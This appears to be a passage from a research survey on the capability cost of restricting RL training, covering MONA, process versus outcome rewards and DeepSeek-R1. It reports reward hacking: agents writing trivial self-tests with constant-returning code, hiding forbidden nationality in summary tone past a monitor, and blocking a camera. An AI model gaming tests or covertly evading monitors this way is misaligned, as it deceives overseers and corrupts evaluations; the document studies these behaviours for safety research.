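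A two-step example shows how a sensible-looking score can break this ordering condition. The hotel's agent first either rewrites the booking function or patches it, then finishes the work carefully or carelessly. The hotel is only an illustration, but the numbers come from a proof in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025).

| Opening decision | Quality after a careful finish | Quality after a careless finish |
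|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 1 | 0 |
| Patch | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The best plan is to rewrite and finish carefully, which gives a quality of 1. Suppose the overseer scores the first decision by the quality a careless worker would reach after it. Rewriting scores 0 and patching scores 1/2, so an agent trained one step at a time patches, finishes carefully and reaches a quality of 2/3. That is a third below the best achievable quality, even though every score accurately predicted how a careless worker would do.

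Training on the sum of such scores over both steps doesn't help, because patching scores 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 and rewriting scores only 0 + 1 = 1. Jia and colleagues prove that the sum does work if we subtract from each step's score what the careless worker would have got from that point on. Careful finishing then scores 1 − 0 = 1 after a rewrite and 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 after a patch, while the opening scores stay at 0 and 1/2. The totals are 1 for rewriting and 2/3 for patching, which are the true qualities.

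That repair depends on adding up rewards across steps. Under a one-step cap, the agent still compares 0 with 1/2 at the opening and chooses the patch. The overseer has to score the opening by how the job would go if the agent did the rest well, which gives 1 against 2/3. These scores can be rough, because Wu and colleagues show that errors smaller than half the gap between the best action and the next best never change the choice. The gap here is 1/3, so any error below 1/6 is harmless.

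Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, satisfies the condition automatically. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that rates how promising each situation is, and sets it to zero at the end of the task. The shaped reward at step t is

r′(t) = r(t) + βΦ(t+1) − Φ(t),

where r(t) is the original reward and β is the discount on later rewards. When training adds up r′ over the rest of the task, every intermediate potential cancels. What remains is the original (discounted) total minus the potential of the current situation. That potential is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so the ranking of actions does not change, even if Φ is badly wrong.

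The guarantee fails under both restrictions. A ban on outcome rewards removes r(t), and the remaining terms add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so training doesn't favour any behaviour over another. Under a one-step cap the terms no longer cancel, because the agent is rewarded only for the immediate change in Φ, and it moves to whichever situation has the highest Φ. Φ then has to rank situations correctly, which again requires good judgement from the overseer.

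Wu and colleagues tested the ordering condition on small models that choose between costly tools to identify a hidden target, a task simple enough to solve exactly. Models trained on the outcome behaved most like the exact solution, while models trained on immediate progress behaved most like a planner that looks one tool call ahead. When the researchers raised the weight that training gives to later progress from 0 towards 1, the models' choices switched from resembling the one-step planner to resembling the exact solution at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. The ordering condition held in all test situations only once the weight reached a value between 0.90 and 0.95. These thresholds are weak evidence about frontier training, because the tasks were tiny and the researchers wrote the step scores by hand. But the results suggest that the capability cost of a horizon cap may rise gradually as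 the cap tightens.

### How much training learns from an outcome

Two rewards can favour the same best strategy but differ in how much computation it takes to find it. In pretraining, every token of text corrects the model a little. If the average token carries two bits that the model could not already predict, 10,000 tokens supply 20,000 bits. An RL attempt of the same length, graded only as a pass or a fail, supplies one bit if the two results are equally likely and less otherwise. If the model passes 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits.

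The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in a 2025 essay that RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pretraining does. Under the two-bit assumption, those ratios correspond to attempts of 500 and 500,000 tokens, so RL's disadvantage grows as tasks get longer.

The best theoretical reason to think a restriction could reduce capability only slightly is that the developer would lose a very sparse source of information and could spend the freed computation on a rich one. Process rewards also supply more feedback per attempt. Fifty steps, each graded yes or no, provide up to fifty bits.

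But bits are not equally useful. Most of what a model learns from a page of text concerns wording, names and facts unrelated to any given task, while a pass or fail result depends on whether the model's own method worked. Selecting one habit out of a thousand takes only about ten bits, so a small amount of feedback can raise a model's scores a great deal if it already has the right habit. The number of bits therefore limits how much new knowledge RL can add to a model without limiting how far RL can raise its benchmark scores.

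### Results on sample complexity

Learning theorists have compared how many attempts a learner needs when it sees a reward for every step with how many it needs when it sees only the total. True step rewards are always at least as informative as the total, because the learner can add them up.

Jia and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. They find that outcome-only data are no harder to learn from, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps H. Their method fits a step-by-step reward to the recorded totals and then trains on the fitted rewards. The error in estimating a strategy's value is at most on the order of

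H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ) / n),

where n is the number of recorded attempts, N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures coverage, the largest factor by which the strategy favours any step compared with the recorded data.

A polynomial bound can still require many attempts. In one comparison with an existing step-level method, the guarantee for outcome-only data requires H³ times as many attempts, or 125,000 times as many for a fifty-step task. Both bounds are upper limits, so the real gap could be much smaller. Coverage is a bigger difficulty for language models. When many paths lead to the same situation, a strategy that is twice as likely as the data to take each of its fifty steps may have a C of about 2. But a language model's situation is everything written so far, so every path leads to a different situation and the factors multiply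 to 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. The guarantee still applies to both kinds of feedback alike, but with C that large it is too weak to be of much use for either.

Frontier developers also train on fresh attempts, where the comparison can come out differently. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a problem that existing methods solve in roughly d²/ε² rounds with step rewards, where d measures the problem's complexity and ε is the permitted error. The paper proves that the same problem is fundamentally harder with outcome rewards alone.

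*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) covers the cases in between, where the learner gets one signal for each of m segments of a task. If the signal is binary, the limits on how fast it can learn depend on exp(H·r/(2m)), where H is the number of steps in the task and r is the largest reward for a step. With H·r = 20, that quantity is about 22,000 for a single signal at the end and about 7 for five signals along the way. If the signal is the sum of the rewards in each segment, adding segments barely helps.

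Outcome rewards for coding and mathematics are often pass or fail, so dividing a long task into separately checked segments could speed up learning considerably, and a short-horizon rule would push developers to do that. But all these results assume that the step or segment rewards are correct. An overseer's approvals contain mistakes and cost money, and an unrestricted developer can buy the same approvals and also train on outcomes. The theorems therefore weaken the case that outcome rewards are indispensable, but they do not show that a developer would do better without them.

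### Eliciting abilities or creating them

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish training that makes a model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce (elicitation) from training that brings new behaviour within reach (creation). The dividing line is the model's "accessible support", the behaviour it can produce in practice with limited sampling and search. They consider it too coarse to say that supervised fine-tuning imitates and RL discovers, a widespread view which implies that a ban on outcome-rewarded training would stop models from ever exceeding their examples.

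RL on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result of such training has a simple form. If the starting model gives answer y with probability p(y), the trained model gives it with probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward and β here sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.2 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time, which looks like a new ability on a benchmark but is elicitation. A model that was right once in a billion attempts improves to about once in seven million.

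If RL on frontier models mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, restricting outcome-rewarded training should have a moderate effect, because other methods can also elicit those abilities. The developer can collect demonstrations of the rare good behaviour or, where a checker exists, let the model try many times and keep the best attempt. Much of the effect would then be a higher cost per task.

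If RL creates abilities, the restricted model's scores may level off below the unrestricted model's, in which case no finite multiplier m closes the gap. Li and Liu place such abilities behind "barriers", where the model must get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, plan far ahead or use tools. Long tasks fit that description best, so a capability loss that looks small on short mathematics problems could be large on week-long projects. Supervised fine-tuning can also create abilities in this sense when the examples come from a stronger source, which under an industry-wide ban would mostly be human experts or search.

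Evidence on which is happening comes largely from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, measured before and after RL. The conclusion depends partly on k, because an answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach for a developer who samples 100. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimate. Repeated training also makes the distinction less clear. If each round starts from the previous round's model, five rounds in the example above would in theory raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to about 99%. In practice, the first round can't reinforce an answer that never turns up in its samples, so progress depends on whether easier successes lead towards the hard one.

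### The geometric definition of the tax

Young's definition of the alignment tax, based on the overlap between safety and capability inside a model, is the most mathematical one available. It treats the model's internal state as a list of d numbers. One direction in that space, v, tracks safety. Each skill also has a direction, the one in which a small change improves the skill fastest, and together these span a capability subspace. The tax rate is

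τ = ‖Pv‖²,

the squared length of v's projection onto the capability subspace. If τ is 0, safety training can leave every skill alone. If τ is 1, no gain in safety is possible without changing some skill. For a shift of limited size, the largest safety gain that leaves capability untouched is √(1 − τ) of the maximum, so a tax rate of 0.09 still permits about 95% of it.

Young also predicts that only part of τ shrinks as models grow. The part that reflects real overlap between safety and a skill remains. The rest comes from packing many unrelated features into limited space, and averages m′/d for m′ unrelated skills in a model with d dimensions. With 100 unrelated skills, this part falls from 2.4% at 4,096 dimensions to 0.6% at 16,384.

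The definition uses the directions of skills the model already has, so it does not cover restrictions on the training objective. A limit on outcome rewards changes which skills the model acquires. For the same reason, the prediction that larger models lose less capability does not carry over. The multiplier for a training restriction could easily grow with scale if larger models gain more from RL.

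### Sign and size

Theory determines the sign of the tax only under fairly strict conditions. If both developers have the same budget, are equally skilled with their methods, and judge their models by the measure used in the comparison, the tax is zero or positive. It is zero if the restricted recipe can rank the best action first at every point without using more of the budget for judging or needing more attempts. The tax on real usefulness can be negative while the developer's tests miss reward hacking.

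None of these arguments establishes how large the capability loss would be. With approval rewards, the loss depends on how often overseers' errors exceed the gap between the best action and the next best, which nobody can derive from first principles for a week of software work. Under a ban on outcome-rewarded training, it depends on how much of the useful behaviour the base model already produces occasionally. Both quantities can be measured, at least in small models.

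## Experiments that restrict the reward or the horizon

Researchers have been measuring such losses since 2022, first in school mathematics and later with agents that act over several steps. Each experiment compares a model trained under something close to one of the three rules with a model trained without it. On the intended task, the restricted models have mostly done about as well as the unrestricted ones, or better. But the tasks were short, and in several experiments the restricted model still received information about outcomes by another route.

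### Grade-school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured two error rates for each model. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of its correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators. For example, one model had to count the face masks a man uses in two days if he changes masks twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly reached 6 a day and doubled that to get 12, the right answer, but it made a trace error by writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

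The purest process recipe was imitation, or supervised fine-tuning on solutions that people had written for the dataset. The purest outcome recipe started from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer, fine-tuned on them and repeated the process. With a majority vote over 96 attempts at test time, final-answer error was 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for the outcome recipe. Trace error was 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for the outcome recipe, although the annotators disagreed often enough that the plausible ranges overlap. If those were the only two recipes, a ban on outcome rewards would not have reduced accuracy, but it would have required more human labour, because imitation needed hundreds of human-written tokens per question and the outcome recipe needed only one to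 four.

An unrestricted developer can also train a model by imitation first and then by reinforcement. To test this, the researchers trained two reward models that score partial solutions. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned from 9,856 labelled steps, which came from annotators marking the first major mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 model-written solutions.

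When the solver trained on the process reward model, each step was its own episode. The solver proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model picked the best, and the solver continued from there. Fine-tuning then trained the solver to imitate the finished chain. An approval reward with an optimisation horizon of one step would work similarly. The table gives the final-answer error (%) of solvers that had all first been trained to imitate the human solutions.

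| Training after imitation | One attempt | Majority vote of 96 | Vote of 96 weighted by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Outcome: keep right answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Process reward model, one step at a time | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

A rule that allowed only imitation would lower the score by 9.9 points with one attempt per question, 4.7 points with a plain vote, and 1.4 points with votes weighted by a reward model. So a developer could get most of the gain from reinforcement at test time instead, if it were willing to run 96 attempts per question and allowed to use a reward model to choose among them. A rule that also permitted process rewards would lower the score by 3.2 points with one attempt, which is less than two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent samples. With weighted votes, the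 drop would be 0.2 points, or about three problems out of 1,319.

However, outcomes still influenced the process solver's training. The researchers had so few step labels that they started the process reward model from the weights of the outcome reward model, which probably makes the restricted solver look better than it would have with step labels alone. For every recipe, they also picked the best of five training rounds by final-answer error on the test set.

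Mathematics is a favourable case too. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training on outcomes therefore taught the model to judge steps, and the two kinds of supervision gave similar results. They expect less agreement where bad behaviour raises the outcome score, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

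### OpenAI's "negative alignment tax"

About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, reported that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. The team started from the base version of GPT-4 and used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Paid labellers marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team trained a process reward model to predict these labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was right. They trained an outcome reward model on 100 solutions per problem, graded automatically by their final answers.

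A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The process reward model's selections were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat the outcome reward model at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead widened as the number grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which could not have been in GPT-4's pretraining data, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

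Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax". Their experiment doesn't support that in the sense used here, mainly because they deliberately kept the solver fixed instead of training it on either reward, and left reinforcement learning for later work. They measured how well each kind of supervision trains a judge to pick among finished answers, so their result doesn't show how much a solver would learn from that judge, or whether long training would lead the solver to wrong solutions that the judge scores highly.

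The baseline is also too weak, since an unrestricted developer could use step labels and outcomes together. The experiment compares two restricted developers, one limited to step labels and the other to outcomes, so at best it shows that supervision by outcomes alone works poorly.

Step labels also cost more, because people had to judge the steps, while a computer checked the final answers at almost no cost. A smaller experiment partly controlled for differences in the data. It used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, so that only the type of label differed. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Some of their lead came from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct. When the large model judged whole solutions instead, outcome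 labels worked noticeably better, but step labels still did better than they did. This is good evidence that a reward model learns more from each solution when the steps are labelled, but a comparison at equal total budget would also have to count the labellers' wages.

Outcomes also helped produce the step labels. Labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers mostly sent them solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because those exposed the model's mistakes. In a smaller test, labels on solutions chosen by a similar method were about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen ones. A developer working on research reports or business plans would have neither aid, because those tasks have no answer key.

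The OpenAI results seem to conflict with DeepMind's near tie. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to having about eighty times as many step labels. In their data, a small amount of process supervision matches a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better when both are plentiful. If that holds elsewhere, the capability lost under a process-reward rule depends heavily on how many good labels a developer can obtain.

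The result did not determine how developers train solvers. DeepSeek tried process reward models while building R1 but reported that they were hard to scale, and it trained on rule-based rewards instead.

### MONA's objective beside ordinary RL's

The experiments in *MONA* isolate the horizon more cleanly, because they give both models identical feedback and change only how far back the rewards travel. Ordinary RL reinforces the action at step i according to the sum

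r(i) + β r(i+1) + β² r(i+2) + … ,

which runs to the end of the task, with β again as the discount on later rewards. MONA reinforces it according to

r(i) + a(i),

where a(i) is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. All of the model's foresight then has to come from the overseer.

The switch takes little engineering. The Google DeepMind team recorded attempts as usual, split each one into single steps, added the approval to the reward if it was not already included, and ran the standard training update on the steps. The developer's main expense is producing good approvals.

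The team also proves two results about how much the method can lose. If the approval equals the future reward an ideal worker would collect after the action, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If it equals the future reward a particular expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as that expert. So a developer with approvals should do at least as well as one who can only imitate the same expert, if the approvals are exact and training finds the optimum. The hotel's agent from the previous section is an example. It trained on scores that assumed a careless finish, and it did better than the careless worker but worse than the best plan.

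### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Suppose the hotel has no tests for its booking function and asks the agent to write ten before it writes the code. In the first *MONA* experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash followed the same two steps on simple Python problems. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to consider coverage. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code.

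The researchers did ten training runs with each method. Both kinds of agent improved for the first 300 to 400 updates. By about 500, the agents under ordinary RL were cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list, one wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. The honest version, which calls Python's sorting function, is eight characters longer and so incurs an extra penalty of 0.016. Later the ordinary agents settled on repeating one test and returning a constant, while the MONA agents kept writing varied tests and working code. The MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality held-out tests. The paper shows both results as curves and does not give final scores.

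Anyone who estimated the capability cost from the training reward would get the wrong sign here. The error has a simple structure. Let h be the amount by which a model's observed score exceeds its score on the intended task. Then

observed gap = true gap + (h for the unrestricted model − h for the restricted model).

A restriction that prevents reward hacking lowers h for the restricted model but not for the unrestricted one, so the observed gap between them overstates the true gap. Cheating distorts time-horizon tests in the same way. Correcting for this requires a second measurement that was not used in training. The DeepMind team could make one because they had chosen problems with known solutions, but there may be no such measurement for a week of open-ended work.

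The experiment provides little evidence about learning new skills. Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, neither method would have improved the model's real performance, though ordinary RL still learned to cheat. MONA recovered a skill that the prompt had suppressed, so this is elicitation in Li and Liu's sense, and probably an easy case of it.

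The overseer's slight preference for thorough tests probably also affected the result. In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, why MONA had not drifted to trivial tests as well. A trivial test can be correct, and a one-step agent gains nothing from writing a harder one. Lindner answered that the grader probably favoured thorough tests a little, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that this was probably the main reason. The team had not run a version with a strict check of correctness. He thinks the mild bias is realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. But if an overseer could not tell the two strategies apart, MONA would not push the agent towards either, and, as Filan pointed out, the result would depend on what the model happened to try first.

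### A score that needed forbidden information

The loan experiment measures the distortion exactly. The agent reads an invented application for a $5,000 loan, summarises it, and then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. A monitor, another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalises any summary that mentions or hints at nationality. A decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

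The researchers built the data so that the labels were biased. The applicant's cash flow predicts the label 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time: every Welsh applicant has the label "accept" and every English one "reject". An agent that follows the rule can therefore earn at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

while an agent that uses nationality can earn 1.

Across five runs, ordinary RL rose above the 0.4 ceiling to a very high score, while MONA settled at about 0.4. The monitor almost never objected to either. The ordinary agents had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For one applicant with almost no disposable income, the summary called the debt ratio very low when the applicant was listed as Welsh, but warned about the thin margin when an otherwise identical application listed the applicant as English. Swapping the nationalities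 while keeping everything else the same, including the label, made the ordinary agents' reward collapse but hardly changed the MONA agents' reward.

So MONA lost as much as 0.6 of a possible 1 in reward, all of which depended on information the designers had forbidden. A benchmark built from biased records like these would show an accuracy loss of up to 30 percentage points, even though the loss on permitted work was roughly zero. However, MONA reached the task's known ceiling because judging cash flow takes a single subtraction, so the experiment could not reveal a true loss that might appear on a task where a good summary needs judgement.

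In one run the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The agent trained with ordinary RL still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended strongly to avoid the subject before training. Most of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from the horizon, and little from the monitor's penalty.

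### Horizon against approval quality

To vary the horizon over longer tasks, the team used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for one point each. A camera ends the game as soon as it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box and one point. But the grid holds two boxes, and the agent can block the camera with one, then push both into the hole. Each move subtracts only 0.01 points and a game can last up to 50 moves, so the agent can nearly double its score by blocking the camera.

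The grid is small enough for the researchers to compute the best behaviour at each optimisation horizon exactly. They modelled approval as the expected future score of an agent that plays as intended, and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made camera-blocking more likely. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

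This is the most direct evidence on a horizon cap, and it suggests that the amount of capability lost depends on the overseer. A developer with excellent approvals could accept a cap of one step and lose almost no capability, while one with poor approvals would lose most of it. A single legal limit would therefore reduce capability by very different amounts for different developers.

Capability also need not fall steadily as the cap on the horizon tightens. The team constructs a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first step on the good path looks attractive, but the bad path looks better over two steps. Full-horizon training always does best in principle, but among shorter horizons, a longer one can do worse.

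MONA can also remove behaviour learned in earlier training. In one experiment, a small neural network started with a strategy of always blocking the camera, and MONA removed that behaviour in about as many steps as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This matters if a rule takes effect after developers have already trained models on outcomes.

### Approval built from simulated outcomes

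Human approval of every step is expensive, but a simulator can provide a substitute. After each action, a fixed model finishes the task in the simulator, and the outcome serves as the approval. The agent still trains with a horizon of one step, so the method appears to comply with a horizon cap.

The DeepMind team tried this on the loan task. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash read each summary and made the decision, and the summary received the same reward as the decision. The hacking came back. The agent learned to write encouraging summaries for Welsh applicants and discouraging ones for English applicants, and the frozen model responded to the tone, though it was not itself hacking the reward. The agent no longer had to coordinate with its own later decisions. It only had to influence the frozen model, and the outcome reward trained it to do so.

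The paper therefore orders approval methods by how much they depend on outcomes. The team expects that the most useful approach will often be for an overseer to estimate how useful an action is without seeing its results, as in the main experiments. Prediction markets are riskier than they look, since traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and bet accordingly, which would reward the trick even if nobody understood it. If approval is based on letting the agent finish the task in a perfect simulator, the incentives are almost the same as in ordinary RL. As approval depends more on outcomes, the observed reward should rise and safety should fall.

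The paper excludes several published methods that generate step rewards automatically from final results, because those rewards still depend on the outcome. These methods are among the cheapest sources of step rewards, so excluding them would make a process-reward rule more expensive. The same objection would apply to the process reward model that Uesato and colleagues initialised from outcome-trained weights. A rule strict enough to keep the safety benefit would require judgement that is independent of results, from people or from models that have not learned it from outcomes.

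### What MONA's designers expect it to cost

The MONA paper describes a performance cost as likely. It says the method would lose brilliant strategies that no overseer would endorse. Shorter steps may also seriously constrain very capable systems, because each step has to be small enough that the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within it, though the paper calls the severity of this constraint uncertain. It does not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can probably detect and fix their reward hacking, and it advises better monitoring first. It says there is a case for using MONA earlier if a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and does not trust its monitor to catch them all.

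That advice dates from 2025. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same order, adding monitoring and containment while keeping the reward. The experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash cannot show whether hacking is still easy enough to detect in the two companies' current models.

The choice of experiments also affects how far the results generalize. The team designed its environments to elicit multi-step hacking, so they show the restriction at its most useful. Another environment, which the team left out of the main results, showed no clear difference between MONA and ordinary RL. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding their limits in the digits of their bids, but settled on bidding honestly up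 to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup. The long horizon offered an advantage that training failed to find, and in such cases capping the horizon does not reduce performance.

Both language-model tasks had only two steps. They can show that cutting the link between steps removes a particular kind of cheating, but not how it would affect an agent that must plan over hundreds of steps. Ordinary RL may teach such an agent useful foresight along with the harmful kind.

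### An imperfect overseer: Heath's extension

In the grid experiments, the approval came from a computed ideal, which no real developer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent project built on DeepMind's released code, replaced that ideal with an overseer that has to learn. Heath first reproduced the original contrast from data files that DeepMind had published, which checks the analysis but is not a second run of the experiment. Ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA with ideal approval never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

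For the learned overseer, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the difference between them served as the approval. The best reported version never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Taken at face value, replacing a perfect overseer with an imperfect one caused a very large capability loss of 88 percentage points.

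The 11.9% figure is hard to trust because it comes from a run of 1,536 steps, while the original runs had about a million. Most of the pilot results also come from single runs. Heath interprets the result as under-training and adds that this may also explain the absence of cheating, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat.

The classifiers could equally be the cause. Heath acknowledges that their signal may be too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, in which case more steps would not help. The headline comparison can't separate the two explanations because it compares a short run using a learned overseer with a long run using an ideal one. Running the ideal overseer for 1,536 steps would separate them and take little compute. If that agent also reached only about 12%, the short run would explain the shortfall, and if it came close to 99.9%, the learned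 overseer would. A million-step run with the learned overseer would then show whether the loss persists, disappears, or turns into cheating as the agent becomes competent.

Even a good result from that run would have a limitation, because one of Heath's classifiers learned from moves that someone had already labelled as hacking. MONA is appealing because it should work when the overseer cannot recognise the hack. An overseer trained without those labels would be a fairer test of how much an approval rule reduces capability, and the test would probably be harder to pass.

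## Reinforcement learning against imitation in open models

Most of the restricted models described above still learned by reinforcement, with a shorter horizon or a different judge. Under a ban on outcome-rewarded training, a developer would have to rely mainly on imitation. Anyone with an open base model can test that substitution directly by training one copy on outcomes and another on worked examples, then giving both the same problems. Several groups have done so since January 2025, and they disagree about which copy does better. They controlled for different things and scored their models differently, but their results differ mostly because of who wrote the worked examples.

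### DeepSeek's two experiments

The best-known evidence for outcome rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model. Before building R1, the team trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

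The 62-point gap between those figures overstates how much capability a ban would remove. The 15.6% is the score of a model that had not yet been trained to answer questions, whereas a developer under a ban would at least fine-tune it on good solutions. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, and its score jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Part of the gain therefore comes from using more computation on each question, which a model can also learn to do by imitating long solutions.

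DeepSeek ran the missing comparison with imitation at a smaller scale. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, with outcome-rewarded RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned another copy on about 800,000 examples produced with R1.

| Test (% correct) | RL on outcomes | Imitating R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH, 500 held-out problems | 91.6 | 94.3 |
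| Graduate-level science questions | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, recent programming problems | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. A company that wants a good small model can rely on this result. It has little bearing on an industry-wide ban on outcome-rewarded training, because R1 had learned to reason through outcome rewards and the imitating model was trained on text that R1 generated.

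Some of the imitation in R1's own training also depended on outcome rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two RL stages in R1's training, with a round of supervised fine-tuning between them. The model from the first RL stage wrote the reasoning examples for that round, and DeepSeek kept the best of them. A list of training stages would show this step as imitation, but outcomes shaped both the model that wrote the examples and the selection of examples. An official enforcing a ban on outcome-rewarded training would have to trace the origin of every fine-tuning dataset.

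DeepSeek also measured a small alignment tax. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. An ablation showed that this reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The team kept the outcome reward throughout, so the experiment measures the performance lost to a readability requirement, not to a ban on outcome rewards.

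### Solving more problems, or solving them more often

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether outcome training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. For mathematics, they compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other groups had trained by RL on GSM8K and MATH. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples, and scored them by pass@k, with k (the number of attempts) running into the hundreds and beyond.

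With one attempt per problem, the RL models were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both results can hold. Suppose the base model solves each problem on 5% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the RL model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.95¹²⁸), while the RL model still solves only the first.

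Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model and the RL model each solved 25 of these. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of them, and the RL model did so for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model solved seven such problems and gave sound reasoning for five of the six that the researchers could judge. These counts are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the base models' results. The result also held for code, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

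If the base model can already produce the solutions, a ban on outcome-rewarded training mostly reduces reliability. Repeated attempts can make up for that only if somebody can recognise a success. The hotel could run its tests on 128 versions of the booking function and keep one that passes, but it could not do the same with 128 versions of a business plan. Pass@k therefore measures what a restricted developer could achieve with a perfect way of choosing between attempts, and pass@1 measures what it gets with none. The practical loss lies between the pass@k gap and the pass@1 gap, and it grows as the work becomes harder to check.

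Yue and colleagues also found that six common RL algorithms performed about equally well. With all of them, the trained model's score at one attempt was well below its base model's score at 256 attempts. The choice of algorithm is therefore unlikely to explain why RL narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. They report that distillation widened this range, as one would expect when the teacher is a stronger, outcome-trained model.

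### One worked solution or twenty-three

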